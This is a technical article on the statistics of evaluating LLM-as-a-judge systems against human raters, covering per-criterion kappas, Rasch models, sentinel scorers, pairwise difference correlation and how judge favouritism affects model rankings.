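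The method needs no human verdicts, which makes it attractive but is also its main weakness. On JudgmentBench, a dataset with human verdicts, an item's score correlated at only 0.127 with agreement. Keeping only high-scoring items still raised agreement with the human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743, though it left fewer items covered. The judges gave positive verdicts in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for the humans, and the filtering did not fully remove this mismatch. The score also does not correct for chance, so an item that every response meets would pass easily.

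### Modelling the individual ratings

Psychometric models, which come from educational testing, start from the individual ratings instead of a table of kappas. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one to the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Their many-facet Rasch model describes the odds that a rater gives a summary the higher of two neighbouring scores:

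log(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

θ_i is the quality of summary i, ρ_r is the severity of rater r, δ_d is the difficulty of getting high scores on aspect d, and τ_c is the threshold between the two scores (unrelated to the τ in partial pooling). If a rater's severity rises by one unit, the odds of the higher score fall by a factor of about 2.7. The severity term absorbs a rater's constant offset, and the aspect term absorbs the differences between criteria that inflate a flattened kappa.

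Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to eight human raters and to 17 openly available judges, then compared the results. They also computed "residual hardness", the average distance between the actual ratings of each summary on each aspect and the model's predictions. A high value means that the raters' scores remain hard to explain after allowing for quality, severity and aspect.

| Spearman's correlation between humans and judges | All raters and judges | Expert raters, judges with at least 7 billion parameters |
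|---|---|---|
| Quality of each summary | 0.371 | 0.688 |
| Residual hardness of each summary on each aspect | 0.089 | 0.092 |

Expert raters and larger judges agreed fairly well on which summaries were good, but hardly agreed on which were hard to rate. The mismatch varied by aspect. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group. By that definition, 75% of ratings for consistency (whether the summary is faithful to the article) were hard for the judges and 51% for the humans. For coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for the humans.

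As Cong and colleagues acknowledge, large residuals can have several causes, including a model that fits poorly. Their model gives each summary a single quality for all four aspects, so a fluent summary with false claims will produce large residuals even if every rater scores it correctly. It also gives each rater a single severity, so if a judge is harsh on coherence and lenient on consistency, that difference ends up in the residuals too. A model with a separate severity for each combination of judge and aspect could capture the difference, but it would have many more values to estimate. Partial pooling is a natural way to keep those estimates stable.

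## What agreement per criterion reveals

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* reports agreement that was far higher on some criteria than overall, and far lower on others. The researchers turned published case descriptions of psychosis into 16 messages that a patient might send, and collected replies from four chatbots. Three AI judges and two human raters then answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, but the raters had no clinical training. When the raters disagreed, they discussed the reply and settled on one answer.

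Over all 448 verdicts, the judges' majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the raters' agreed answers. Kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply fails to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encourages, embellishes or expands on the delusion. The second question is important. For example, one chatbot advised a user who felt hunted by green shadows to put up a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical".

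Sampling error probably can't account for a range as wide as 0.34 to 0.97. If the true kappa were 0.74 on all seven criteria, the lowest of seven estimates would average about 0.63 with balanced verdicts, or 0.54 if 90% of the verdicts were the same. The four replies to each message are related, which adds some noise, but 0.34 would still be unusually low. A single disagreement in 64 replies would give a kappa of about 0.97. The paper warns that the per-criterion kappas may change with more samples, and the order of the criteria between the two extremes could easily change too.

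The researchers suggest that "embellishes" is too abstract. Checking for a referral only requires seeing whether the reply contains one, but identifying embellishment requires distinguishing between sympathising with a belief and adding to it. People may also find that distinction hard to make. The two raters' kappa was 0.80 before their discussions, but that figure covers all seven criteria. If they agreed well on embellishment, 0.34 points to a weakness in the judges, but if they agreed poorly, the question itself needs rewriting.

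### Negative kappas and strict judges

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with those of the original model. For each of 100 research goals, three of the experts chose the better plan on five criteria and gave each plan an overall score. Three AI judges made the same comparisons. The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts' majority, with percent agreement in brackets.

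| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 0.33 (83.6%) | 0.26 (83.8%) | −0.09 (78.0%) |
| Soundness | 0.32 (80.5%) | 0.03 (77.3%) | 0.05 (69.6%) |
| Clear to execute | 0.33 (65.8%) | 0.09 (50.0%) | 0.22 (64.1%) |
| Feasibility | 0.23 (70.9%) | 0.16 (62.8%) | 0.20 (73.3%) |
| Predicted outcomes | 0.41 (78.6%) | 0.01 (75.6%) | −0.05 (55.4%) |
| Overall preference (asked separately) | 0.44 ± 0.20 | 0.27 ± 0.23 | 0.08 ± 0.16 |

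Claude's two negative kappas are compatible with a judge whose choices are unrelated to the experts', because with fewer than 100 comparisons a kappa near 0 has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The paper therefore reads too much into them when it takes them as a sign of systematic disagreement with people. Claude's 78% agreement with the experts on requirements is also consistent with unrelated choices. Experts preferred the trained model's plan on that criterion 77% of the time, and the kappa implies that Claude usually did too, so the two would agree on about 80% of goals by chance.

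Goel and colleagues also say agreement is higher on objective criteria, such as addressing the requirements, than on subjective ones, such as clarity. This holds for percent agreement but not for kappa. GPT-5's kappa is the same on both criteria, and Claude's is higher on clarity.

The table is weak evidence that any judge is better on one criterion than on another. Five estimates of the same true kappa, each with a standard error of 0.10, would on average span 0.23 from lowest to highest. GPT-5's five estimates span 0.18, Gemini's 0.25 and Claude's 0.31. The table is stronger evidence of differences between judges, since GPT-5 has the highest kappa in every row.

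The low kappas may also reflect disagreement among the experts, who were unanimous on the better plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time regardless of the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Experts who gave both plans the same score may explain part of the shortfall, and GPT-5 could hardly have reached 0.44 if the votes were pure noise, but the experts still don't seem to have agreed much on these comparisons.

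The judges were much stricter than the experts on the requirements specific to each research goal, and sampling error is not a plausible explanation for this difference. Each goal had ten such requirements, which a language model had extracted from a published paper, and both experts and judges decided whether each plan met them. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the expert majority's fails but only 22% to 49% of its passes. For the trained model's plans, these figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the requirements, while Gemini passed 40%, Claude 29% and GPT-5 25%.

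GPT-5's kappa on these requirements was only 0.10, but the maximum possible was about 0.12, because the experts passed 84% of the requirements and GPT-5 passed 25%. GPT-5 was far stricter than the experts and seldom passed a requirement they had failed. The experts tended to pass a requirement if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges had to fail it if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for instance by being vague or needlessly expensive.

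### Conventions missing from the rubric

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that human raters often follow conventions that the judges never see. They gave several judges the same criterion texts and compared their verdicts with human labels from seven public benchmarks. For ELLIPSE, the collection of student essays, two trained raters scored six traits on a five-level scale, and the label is their average rounded to a whole level. The sample has 258 essays. The last column in each half of the table compares one rater with the other.

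| Trait | Same level: GPT-5.6 Luna | Same level: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same level: raters | Quadratic kappa: Luna | Quadratic kappa: Gemini | Quadratic kappa: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 39.9% | 45.3% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 32.2% | 52.7% | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 29.5% | 60.1% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 24.8% | 51.2% | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
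| Grammar | 1.6% | 19.0% | 50.4% | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Conventions | 5.4% | 33.7% | 48.4% | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Luna gave the same grammar score as the label on only 4 of the 258 essays (1.6%). The raters agreed with each other about as well on grammar as on the other traits, so grammar isn't unusually hard for people to score. The difference between 1.6% and 44.6% is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The kappas probably have margins of error around ±0.1, so the order of Gemini's middle traits is uncertain.

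Luna's grammar scores averaged almost two levels below the labels. Luna put 192 essays at the lowest level, which the raters used only once in 516 grammar ratings. The rubric calls the top grammar level "native-like facility", and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters, unlike the judges, scored the essays by a standard suited to the group of learners who wrote them. If so, much of the disagreement is about how strictly to score rather than which essays are better. The results of moving every prediction up one level support this. Across the six traits, Luna would then match 46.8% of labels and Gemini 59.6%, while the two raters matched each other on 51.4%.

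Part of Gemini's shortfall comes from how Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the labels. Nearly half of the averages fell midway between two levels and were rounded up. Rounding them down would raise Gemini's overall match from 29.8% to 57.6% with no change to its scores, while Luna's would still reach only 28.6%.

USR, a benchmark of chatbot replies, comes close to a natural experiment because it uses the same description of an "engaging" reply for two sets of conversations, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply on a three-point scale.

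| Same level on "engaging" | Topical-Chat (72 replies) | PersonaChat (60 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 23.3% |
| One rater against the others | 58.8% | 61.1% |

Agreement falls by more than 30 points between the two columns, even though the judges and the wording are the same. Each sample comes from only 12 conversation contexts, so the margins of error are wider than you would expect from the number of replies, but a gap this large should still exceed them. Raising the judges' scores by one level would increase agreement on PersonaChat to between 72% and 80% but reduce it on Topical-Chat to about 35% to 41%, so no single correction works everywhere for this criterion.

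The description of the top level mentions presenting an interesting fact. Topical-Chat replies draw on facts given to the speaker, so a judge can look for one in the text. PersonaChat replies draw on a made-up personality, but the raters still gave most of them the top level, presumably for some other reason. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the two sets also differ in how raters were assigned to conversations, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

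A convention can also concern when a criterion applies. In FED, another dialogue benchmark, one criterion is "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." Many raters answered "not applicable", mostly noting that the system had made no errors, and the label is the average of the remaining ratings. Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer, abstained on 17 of 25 dialogues. It answered "no" for the other eight and was wrong every time. Eight dialogues are too few to estimate an agreement rate, but reading them is enough to reveal the unstated condition that the system must have made an error.

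The study has 31 criteria with several raters and a scale of at least three levels. On 12 of them, the average rate at which Jev and the three language model judges matched human raters was more than 15 points below the rate at which human raters matched each other. On 11 of those 12, the judges' scores averaged more than half a level too low. On the 15 criteria where their average offset was under 0.3 levels, they fell no more than 6 points short. Some of this relationship is automatic, since scoring too low reduces exact matches. Rao and Callison-Burch also chose these cutoffs after seeing the data.

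The Decider, a second classifier, is an important exception to their explanation. It received the same ELLIPSE texts and in one configuration matched 51.0% of the labels, almost the same as the raters' 51.4%. A judge can evidently follow the conventions without being given them in its instructions. The Decider may have learned something about how people use such scales from its training data, which consist largely of existing labelled datasets, but that is a guess. Rao and Callison-Burch leave the result unexplained and call their account exploratory, because they worked out the conventions from the judges' errors. They propose testing the account with sample essays for each level and a grammar scale that names observable features.

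On the chemistry answers in the RiceChem benchmark, adding a fixed instruction to check whether the answer satisfies the criterion raised Jev's accuracy by 9.6 points over 27 criteria. The gain was 43.2 points on one criterion, which stated that "any additional energy becomes kinetic energy" without saying what to check. That gain is reliable because it is based on about 300 answers. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 30.8 points on a medical criterion that responses meet by containing no harmful inaccuracies, but that loss amounts to only four verdicts out of 13.

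### A human reference for each criterion

Human agreement differs between criteria too, so one overall human figure can make a judge look bad on a criterion that nobody applies consistently, or acceptable on one that people find easy. If a human rating is the true quality plus independent noise, then even a judge that measured the true quality perfectly would have a correlation with the ratings of only

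r_max = √R

where R is the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between responses.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports this reliability for each criterion. Three of the study's four trained raters scored each of 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. The reliability of a single rating was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence. The judge's highest possible correlation with one rater would therefore be about 0.74 for accuracy and 0.70 for the other two. Averaging three raters raises these limits to 0.88 and 0.86. Because the limits are so similar, a much lower correlation on one criterion would suggest that the judge is weaker on it.

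The study can't show whether that happened. Its correlations between judge and human scores use the average scores of only five models. The highest correlation, 0.90, is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.04), but it is one of 15 combinations of human criteria and judge metrics. It also pairs the raters' scores for coherence with the judge's scores for faithfulness. The judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.36 with the raters' coherence scores, and the judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations a perfect score for coherence.

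The disagreements on single items are more instructive. A speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, while the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly expressed astonishment. Part of this disagreement came from the study's design, since the raters were instructed to reward capturing implied meaning, while the judge's metric penalised unsupported information. Giving two criteria similar names is therefore not enough to make a judge's scores comparable with people's.

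The rate at which humans agree with each other also needs checking before it is used as a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the physicians in their sample from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, matched each other 98.1% of the time. But every case on which the physicians tied had been removed from the data, so the remaining cases with exactly two physicians were necessarily unanimous. On the 50 cases with at least three physicians, the figure was 87.3%. A judge that seems much worse than physicians when compared with the first figure might be close to them when compared with the second.

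A judge that beats the reference hasn't necessarily done better than people. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, three language model judges matched between 65% and 72% of the labels, while individual raters matched the average of the others 55% of the time. The judges had an easier target, because the labels averaged all three raters, whereas each rater was compared with the average of only two. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68% of the labels.

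### Rubrics of one-off criteria

Agreement per criterion can't be analyzed in the same way when each criterion applies to only one prompt. *ResearchRubrics* has 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, with between 20 and 43 per question. Nine annotators graded reports from three AI research assistants, so each criterion has only three reports on which to compare an AI judge with human raters.

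Picking out the criteria with the most disagreements has the same problem. If a judge disagreed with the annotators on a quarter of all verdicts at random, it would disagree on all three verdicts for about 40 criteria (2,593 × 0.25³). Finding 150 such criteria would show that the judge misreads some of them, but roughly a quarter could still be there by chance.

The paper instead reports macro F1 for each combination of judge and research assistant, over all the criteria together. With yes/no grading, the scores are the 0.72 to 0.76 given earlier. Each score is computed from about 2,600 verdicts, but those verdicts cover only 101 questions, so a realistic margin of error is two or three points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking as the most reliable judge is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

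When graders could also mark a criterion as partially satisfied, macro F1 fell from 0.730 to 0.545 on average. The paper rounds this 18.5-point drop to about 20 and attributes it to the ambiguity of partial credit, but much of it comes simply from having a third possible verdict. A judge that guesses at the same rates as the humans has an expected macro F1 of about 1/k with k possible verdicts, so adding a third lowers the guessing score from 0.50 to 0.33. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the judges' score still falls, from 46% to 32%.

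Some of that remaining fall is also unavoidable. The researchers obtained the yes/no verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", which erases every disagreement between the two grades. The result is a good reason not to compare macro F1 across grading schemes, but it is weaker evidence that partial credit confuses judges.

An evaluator can also learn about one-off criteria by changing the wording of all of them in the same way. Adding short examples of what would satisfy a criterion raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points with yes/no grading. The gain is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if judges lack the annotators' unwritten assumptions. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered macro F1 by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing.

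### Grouping criteria by kind

Evaluators can get larger samples by grouping similar one-off criteria. *ResearchRubrics* sorts its criteria into six kinds: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. The paper uses these kinds to analyse where the research assistants fail, but evaluators could also compute agreement for each one. With three reports per question, there are 7,779 verdict pairs for each judge. The average of about 1,300 pairs per kind is enough to detect a difference of several points, even after allowing for clustering.

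If an evaluator knew, for example, that a judge is reliable on references but not on synthesis, they could send only the synthesis criteria to human graders, or add examples to those criteria.

Comparisons between groups of criteria depend on how the analyst assigns criteria to groups. A criterion requiring a recommendation between two products could count as an explicit requirement or as instruction following. An analyst who has already seen the verdicts can, without meaning to, assign such criteria in a way that exaggerates the differences between groups. Even a plausible grouping can easily mislead. For example, the contrast between the objective and subjective criteria of Goel and colleagues disappears when agreement is measured with kappa instead of percent agreement.

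Reporting agreement for groups of related criteria can also hide large differences between them. An essay rubric could reasonably group grammar with conventions such as spelling and punctuation under "language mechanics", but in the ELLIPSE data, Gemini's kappa was lowest on grammar (0.23) and highest on conventions (0.40). Its share of exact matches was 19.0% on grammar and 33.7% on conventions. Both traits were scored on the same 258 essays, and the gap in exact matches is well beyond sampling error.

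Evaluators can guard against the first problem by fixing the groups before looking at any verdicts and having a second person sort the criteria independently. They can also test whether the groups matter:

1. Compute agreement for each group and record the gap between the highest and the lowest.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the criteria for each prompt, keeping each criterion's verdicts together, and compute the gap again.
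3. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens often, the groups are little help in finding where the judge goes wrong. If it is rare, the difference between groups is probably real, though an individual criterion may still differ greatly from the rest of its group. Partial pooling within groups has the same limitation, and three verdict pairs per criterion are too few to overcome it.

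## Agreement per evaluated model and agreement on model rankings

"Agreement per model" can mean how well the judge's verdicts on one model's outputs match human verdicts on the same outputs. It can also mean ranking agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of the models matches the ranking from human scores. A judge can do well on either measure and fail on the other.

Suppose human raters pass 80% of model A's responses, 60% of B's and 40% of C's. A judge that identifies which model wrote a response, then passes it at random with those same probabilities, will rank the three models correctly if it grades enough responses. Its kappa on each model's outputs is 0. Now suppose the human pass rates are 70%, 68% and 66%. Another judge matches 90% of the human verdicts on each model, but its pass rates are 67%, 68% and 69%. Its kappa is about 0.77 on each model, yet it ranks the models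 in reverse order.

### Four groupings of the same scores

Gao and colleagues divide the three earlier procedures (flattening, averaging coefficients and averaging scores first) into four groupings, because an evaluator can average coefficients over either prompts or models. As before, x is the judge's score, z is the human score and c is any correlation coefficient, for N models (indexed by i) and M prompts (indexed by j). If each response in the 480-pair example is scored by the share of its eight criteria that it meets, there are 60 scores from each rater.

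| Grouping | Formula | Coefficients in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global (flattening) | c(all xᵢⱼ, all zᵢⱼ) | One, from 60 responses |
| Per input | (1/M) Σⱼ c(x₁ⱼ … xₙⱼ, z₁ⱼ … zₙⱼ), where n = N | 20, from 3 responses each |
| Per model | (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ₁ … xᵢₘ, zᵢ₁ … zᵢₘ), where m = M | Three, from 20 responses each |
| Model averages | c(x̄₁ … x̄ₙ, z̄₁ … z̄ₙ), where n = N | One, from 3 averages |

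The per-model grouping measures agreement on the verdicts about each model, and correlating the model averages measures ranking agreement. The per-input grouping shows whether the judge orders the models correctly on a single prompt. The global grouping mixes all of these together. (It would also be possible to average each prompt's scores over the models and correlate the results across prompts, but Gao and colleagues leave this out because it may only reflect which prompts are difficult.)

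They combined the four groupings with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients to get 12 measures, and put each measure through two tests. The tests used six datasets, divided by subset and rating aspect into 30, and the scores of 32 automatic methods. Eighteen of these methods were GPT models with different prompts and settings, and the rest were older methods such as counting the words shared with a reference text.

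The first test checks how well a measure tells two scoring methods apart. For each of the 496 pairs of methods, the researchers randomly swapped the two methods' scores on individual texts 1,000 times and computed the share of trials in which the shuffled difference in correlation was at least as large as the real one. This share is a p-value, and a lower average p-value across pairs means a more discriminating measure. The second test checks whether a measure gives a stable ranking. The researchers split the prompts into random halves, ranked the 32 methods on each half, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

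| Grouping | Average p-value: Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Stability: Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Per input | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Per model | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| Model averages | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 |

The global grouping with Pearson's correlation did best on both tests. With Pearson's, model averages also beat the per-model grouping on both tests, so Gao and colleagues' conclusion that model averages do worst holds only for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients.

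The results for rankings are probably poor because 20 of the 30 datasets cover only five or six models. Five models make ten pairs, so tau can change only in steps of 0.2, and many of the 32 scoring methods must end up with the same value. Pearson's correlation avoids most of these ties because it uses the distances between the averages.

Neither test shows that a measure rewards the right thing. Ranking the 32 methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

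### Scorers that never see the translation

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) tests what a measure rewards by using "sentinel" scorers, which are trained on human ratings of translations but given too little information to judge them properly. One gets only the original sentence, another only a human reference translation, and the third only the translation it has to score. A measure that ranks these scorers highly must be rewarding something other than the ability to judge translations.

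DiIanni and Deutsch compare the sentinels with the real scoring methods on English–German data from 2024. The last column shows their proposed replacement, the correlation between score differences.

| Scorer | Global Pearson (rank of 26) | Pairwise difference correlation (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, the best method | 0.459 (1) | 0.443 (1) |
| Sees only the translation | 0.306 (10) | 0.223 (16) |
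| Sees only the original | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) |
| Sees only the reference | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) |
| BLEU, which counts shared word sequences | 0.149 (22) | 0.151 (23) |

A scorer given only the source sentence assigns every translation of it the same score, so it can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one. Its global correlation is still 0.262, well above BLEU's, probably because some sentences are hard for every system and the scorer has learned from earlier ratings to recognize them.

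Part of the correlation between real scoring methods and human ratings can arise in the same way. Perrella and colleagues found that the evaluation procedures then in use favoured methods trained to imitate human ratings, and worry that the best of these methods rely on spurious correlations in their training data.

Evaluators who use rubrics can run a similar check by giving the judge the prompt and the criterion without the response, then computing its agreement with the human raters. If the judge's global agreement is only slightly higher when it sees the response, that figure is weak evidence that the judge reads responses well.

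### Correlating differences instead of scores

The proposed replacement rests on an identity. For n items,

Σₐ Σ_b (xₐ − x_b)(zₐ − z_b) = 2n Σₐ (xₐ − x̄)(zₐ − z̄)

The same factor of 2n appears in the denominator of Pearson's correlation and cancels. Correlating the scores therefore gives the same result as correlating the differences between all pairs of items. In the running example, the global correlation compares 1,770 pairs of responses. Only 60 of these pairs consist of two models' answers to the same prompt, and the other 1,710 consist of answers to different prompts.

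Pairwise difference correlation keeps only the differences within a prompt:

r = Σ(xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)(zᵢⱼ − zₖⱼ) / √( Σ(xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)² × Σ(zᵢⱼ − zₖⱼ)² )

where the sums run over all prompts j and all pairs of models i and k. If every model answers every prompt, there is a shortcut. Subtract each prompt's average from its scores, separately for the judge and the human, and compute an ordinary Pearson correlation from what is left. A judge that only knows which prompts are hard then has nothing but zeros, and its correlation counts as 0.

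The per-input grouping also compares only answers to the same prompt, but it gives every prompt equal weight. If one translation of a sentence has a trivial error and the rest are perfect, that error determines the sentence's entire correlation. Pairwise difference correlation puts all the differences on one scale, so the error has little effect.

DiIanni and Deutsch tested the measures by adding different kinds of noise to the human scores. When they shifted all the scores for a sentence by the same random amount, only the global correlation fell. Pairwise difference correlation was also robust to random errors on individual translations, but not to extreme scores.

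The pairwise difference correlation also changed fairly little when they shifted all the scores of one system. They count this as an advantage, because correlations between system averages are meant to detect such shifts. But it means that a good pairwise difference correlation can't rule out that the judge favours one system. The correlation also rises when a judge gives better models higher scores, regardless of how good their responses to individual prompts were. An evaluator can remove this effect by subtracting each model's average score as well as each prompt's.

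### Why averages agree so well

Averaging can turn almost no agreement on single responses into almost perfect agreement on models. Suppose the models' true quality has a variance of 0.04. The judge and the human each add an independent error with a variance of 1 to every score. Neither rater can tell a model's good responses from its bad ones, so within each model their scores are unrelated. If both raters score n responses from every model, the expected correlation between their model averages is about

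r = 0.04 / (0.04 + 1/n)

For a single response this is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. For averages of 400 responses it is 0.04/0.0425, or 0.94, because averaging cancels most of the error but leaves the differences between models the same size. This is how Gao and colleagues could find, for the same judge, an average correlation of 0.31 within models and 0.92 between model averages.

The high figure isn't an illusion. A judge like this really would be useful for ranking models, as long as its errors are independent. But favouritism is an error that repeats on every response from the same model, so it survives averaging. If the judge's offset varies from model to model with a variance of φ², the correlation becomes

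r = 0.04 / √( (0.04 + φ² + 1/n)(0.04 + 1/n) )

The last column below uses φ² = 0.04, which makes the judge's favouritism as large as the real differences between the models.

| Responses per model | No favouritism | With favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Favouritism changes the correlation on single responses by less than 0.001, so nobody would detect it from agreement at that level. On averages of 400 responses, it lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.68, and more data cannot raise the correlation above 0.71.

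More data can make a wrong ranking more likely. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.2, but the judge scores B higher by 0.3 on average. With 25 responses from each model, the judge ranks A first by chance 36% of the time. With 400 responses, this falls to 8%.

### Nine models and five judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether judges that disagree with people on single verdicts still rank models the way people do. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, they registered a prediction that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. They used 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The battles were between nine models and covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs.

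Five judges evaluated each battle twice, once with the answers in each order. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, it counted as a tie. Han and Kim then ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the human ranking | Extra score for Anthropic's models | Extra score for its own provider's models, compared with others |
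|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | +0.101 | +0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | +0.072 | +0.129 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | −0.104 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | +0.245 | −0.039 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | −0.110 | +0.193 |

A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so an extra score of +0.10 means the judge gave those models 10 more points out of 100 than the voters did.

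The median kappa was 0.22. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, so the prediction of stable rankings failed. A tau of 0.89 means that two of the 36 model pairs are in the wrong order, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means fifteen.

The kappas understate agreement because Han and Kim left out battles that the user had called a tie, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. Flash-Lite called 15% of battles a tie, so its kappa would be only about 0.74 even if all its other verdicts matched the votes. Assuming that verdicts split evenly between left and right, its actual kappa implies that when it chose a winner, it agreed with the voter about 70% of the time. For Luna the figure is about 54%. Each battle also has only one user's vote, so the study can't show how often a second user would have voted the same way.

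Random disagreement could explain Luna's tau of 0.17, so the tau alone doesn't show that Luna has systematic preferences that distort its ranking. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones, but with disagreements that fell at random. All five observed taus lay within the range that 95% of these simulations produced.

If Luna agrees with voters on 54% of its decided battles and its errors are random, a model that wins 60% of human votes against a rival would win only about 51% of Luna's. With around 120 battles per pair, that win rate has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the two models is nearly random. Nine models provide too few pairs to tell whether noise or favouritism distorted the ranking.

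The last two columns of the table are more informative, because each figure is based on hundreds or thousands of battles. Opus and Sonnet favour their own provider's models, so they rank Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters rank it seventh. Random errors can produce a similar pattern, since they pull every score towards 0.5, raising the scores of weak models and lowering those of strong ones. That could explain part of Luna's +0.245, because the voters ranked the three Anthropic models last, but it can't explain why Opus gives Google's models 0.081 too much, since the voters ranked one of them first and the other fourth.

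Favouritism doesn't always lower ranking agreement, though. Flash-Lite favours its own provider more than any other judge does, yet it shares the highest tau. It overrates the models from Google and OpenAI, which voters put in the first four places, and underrates Anthropic's, which they put in the last three, so its preferences mostly exaggerate the human order. With a different set of models, such as one where Google's newest model was mediocre, the same preferences could lower its tau substantially. A high tau on one set of models is therefore weak evidence that a judge will rank another set correctly.

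Han and Kim also checked whether more verdicts would help. For the 23 pairs where the human win rate was at least ten points from 50%, they drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the human favourite on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on 8 pairs. Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every sample size available. On those pairs, the judge either preferred the other model or rated the two too similarly.

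Without human votes, checking one judge against a judge from another provider helped catch such errors only by filtering out Luna. On the 23 pairs with a statistically significant human preference (the same count as before, but under a different definition), Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 and was right on 7 of them. When Han and Kim also required Haiku to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on one. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

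The study has some limits. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting rather than the model. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons. An Arena vote records what one user liked. The larger Claude judges agreed with voters less than the small one did, possibly because they applied stricter standards of correctness.

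### Easy pairs of models

Ranking agreement depends on which models are in the ranking. If one model is much better than another, almost any judge will put them in the right order, and every such pair raises tau.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured how much these easy pairs matter. The paper used older scoring methods, but the argument applies equally to AI judges. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in a summary with those in a reference summary, had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs of the 16 systems in SummEval, but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs whose BERTScores were closest.

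The results for ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, were worse. Its tau was 0.45 over all pairs of systems in SummEval and 0.73 in a second dataset with 25 systems. In a survey of recent papers, the average reported improvement for a new system was 0.5 ROUGE points. On pairs of systems that differed by no more than that, tau was 0.08 in SummEval and 0.0 in the other dataset, so ROUGE-1 was little or no better than chance at the comparisons researchers typically used it for.

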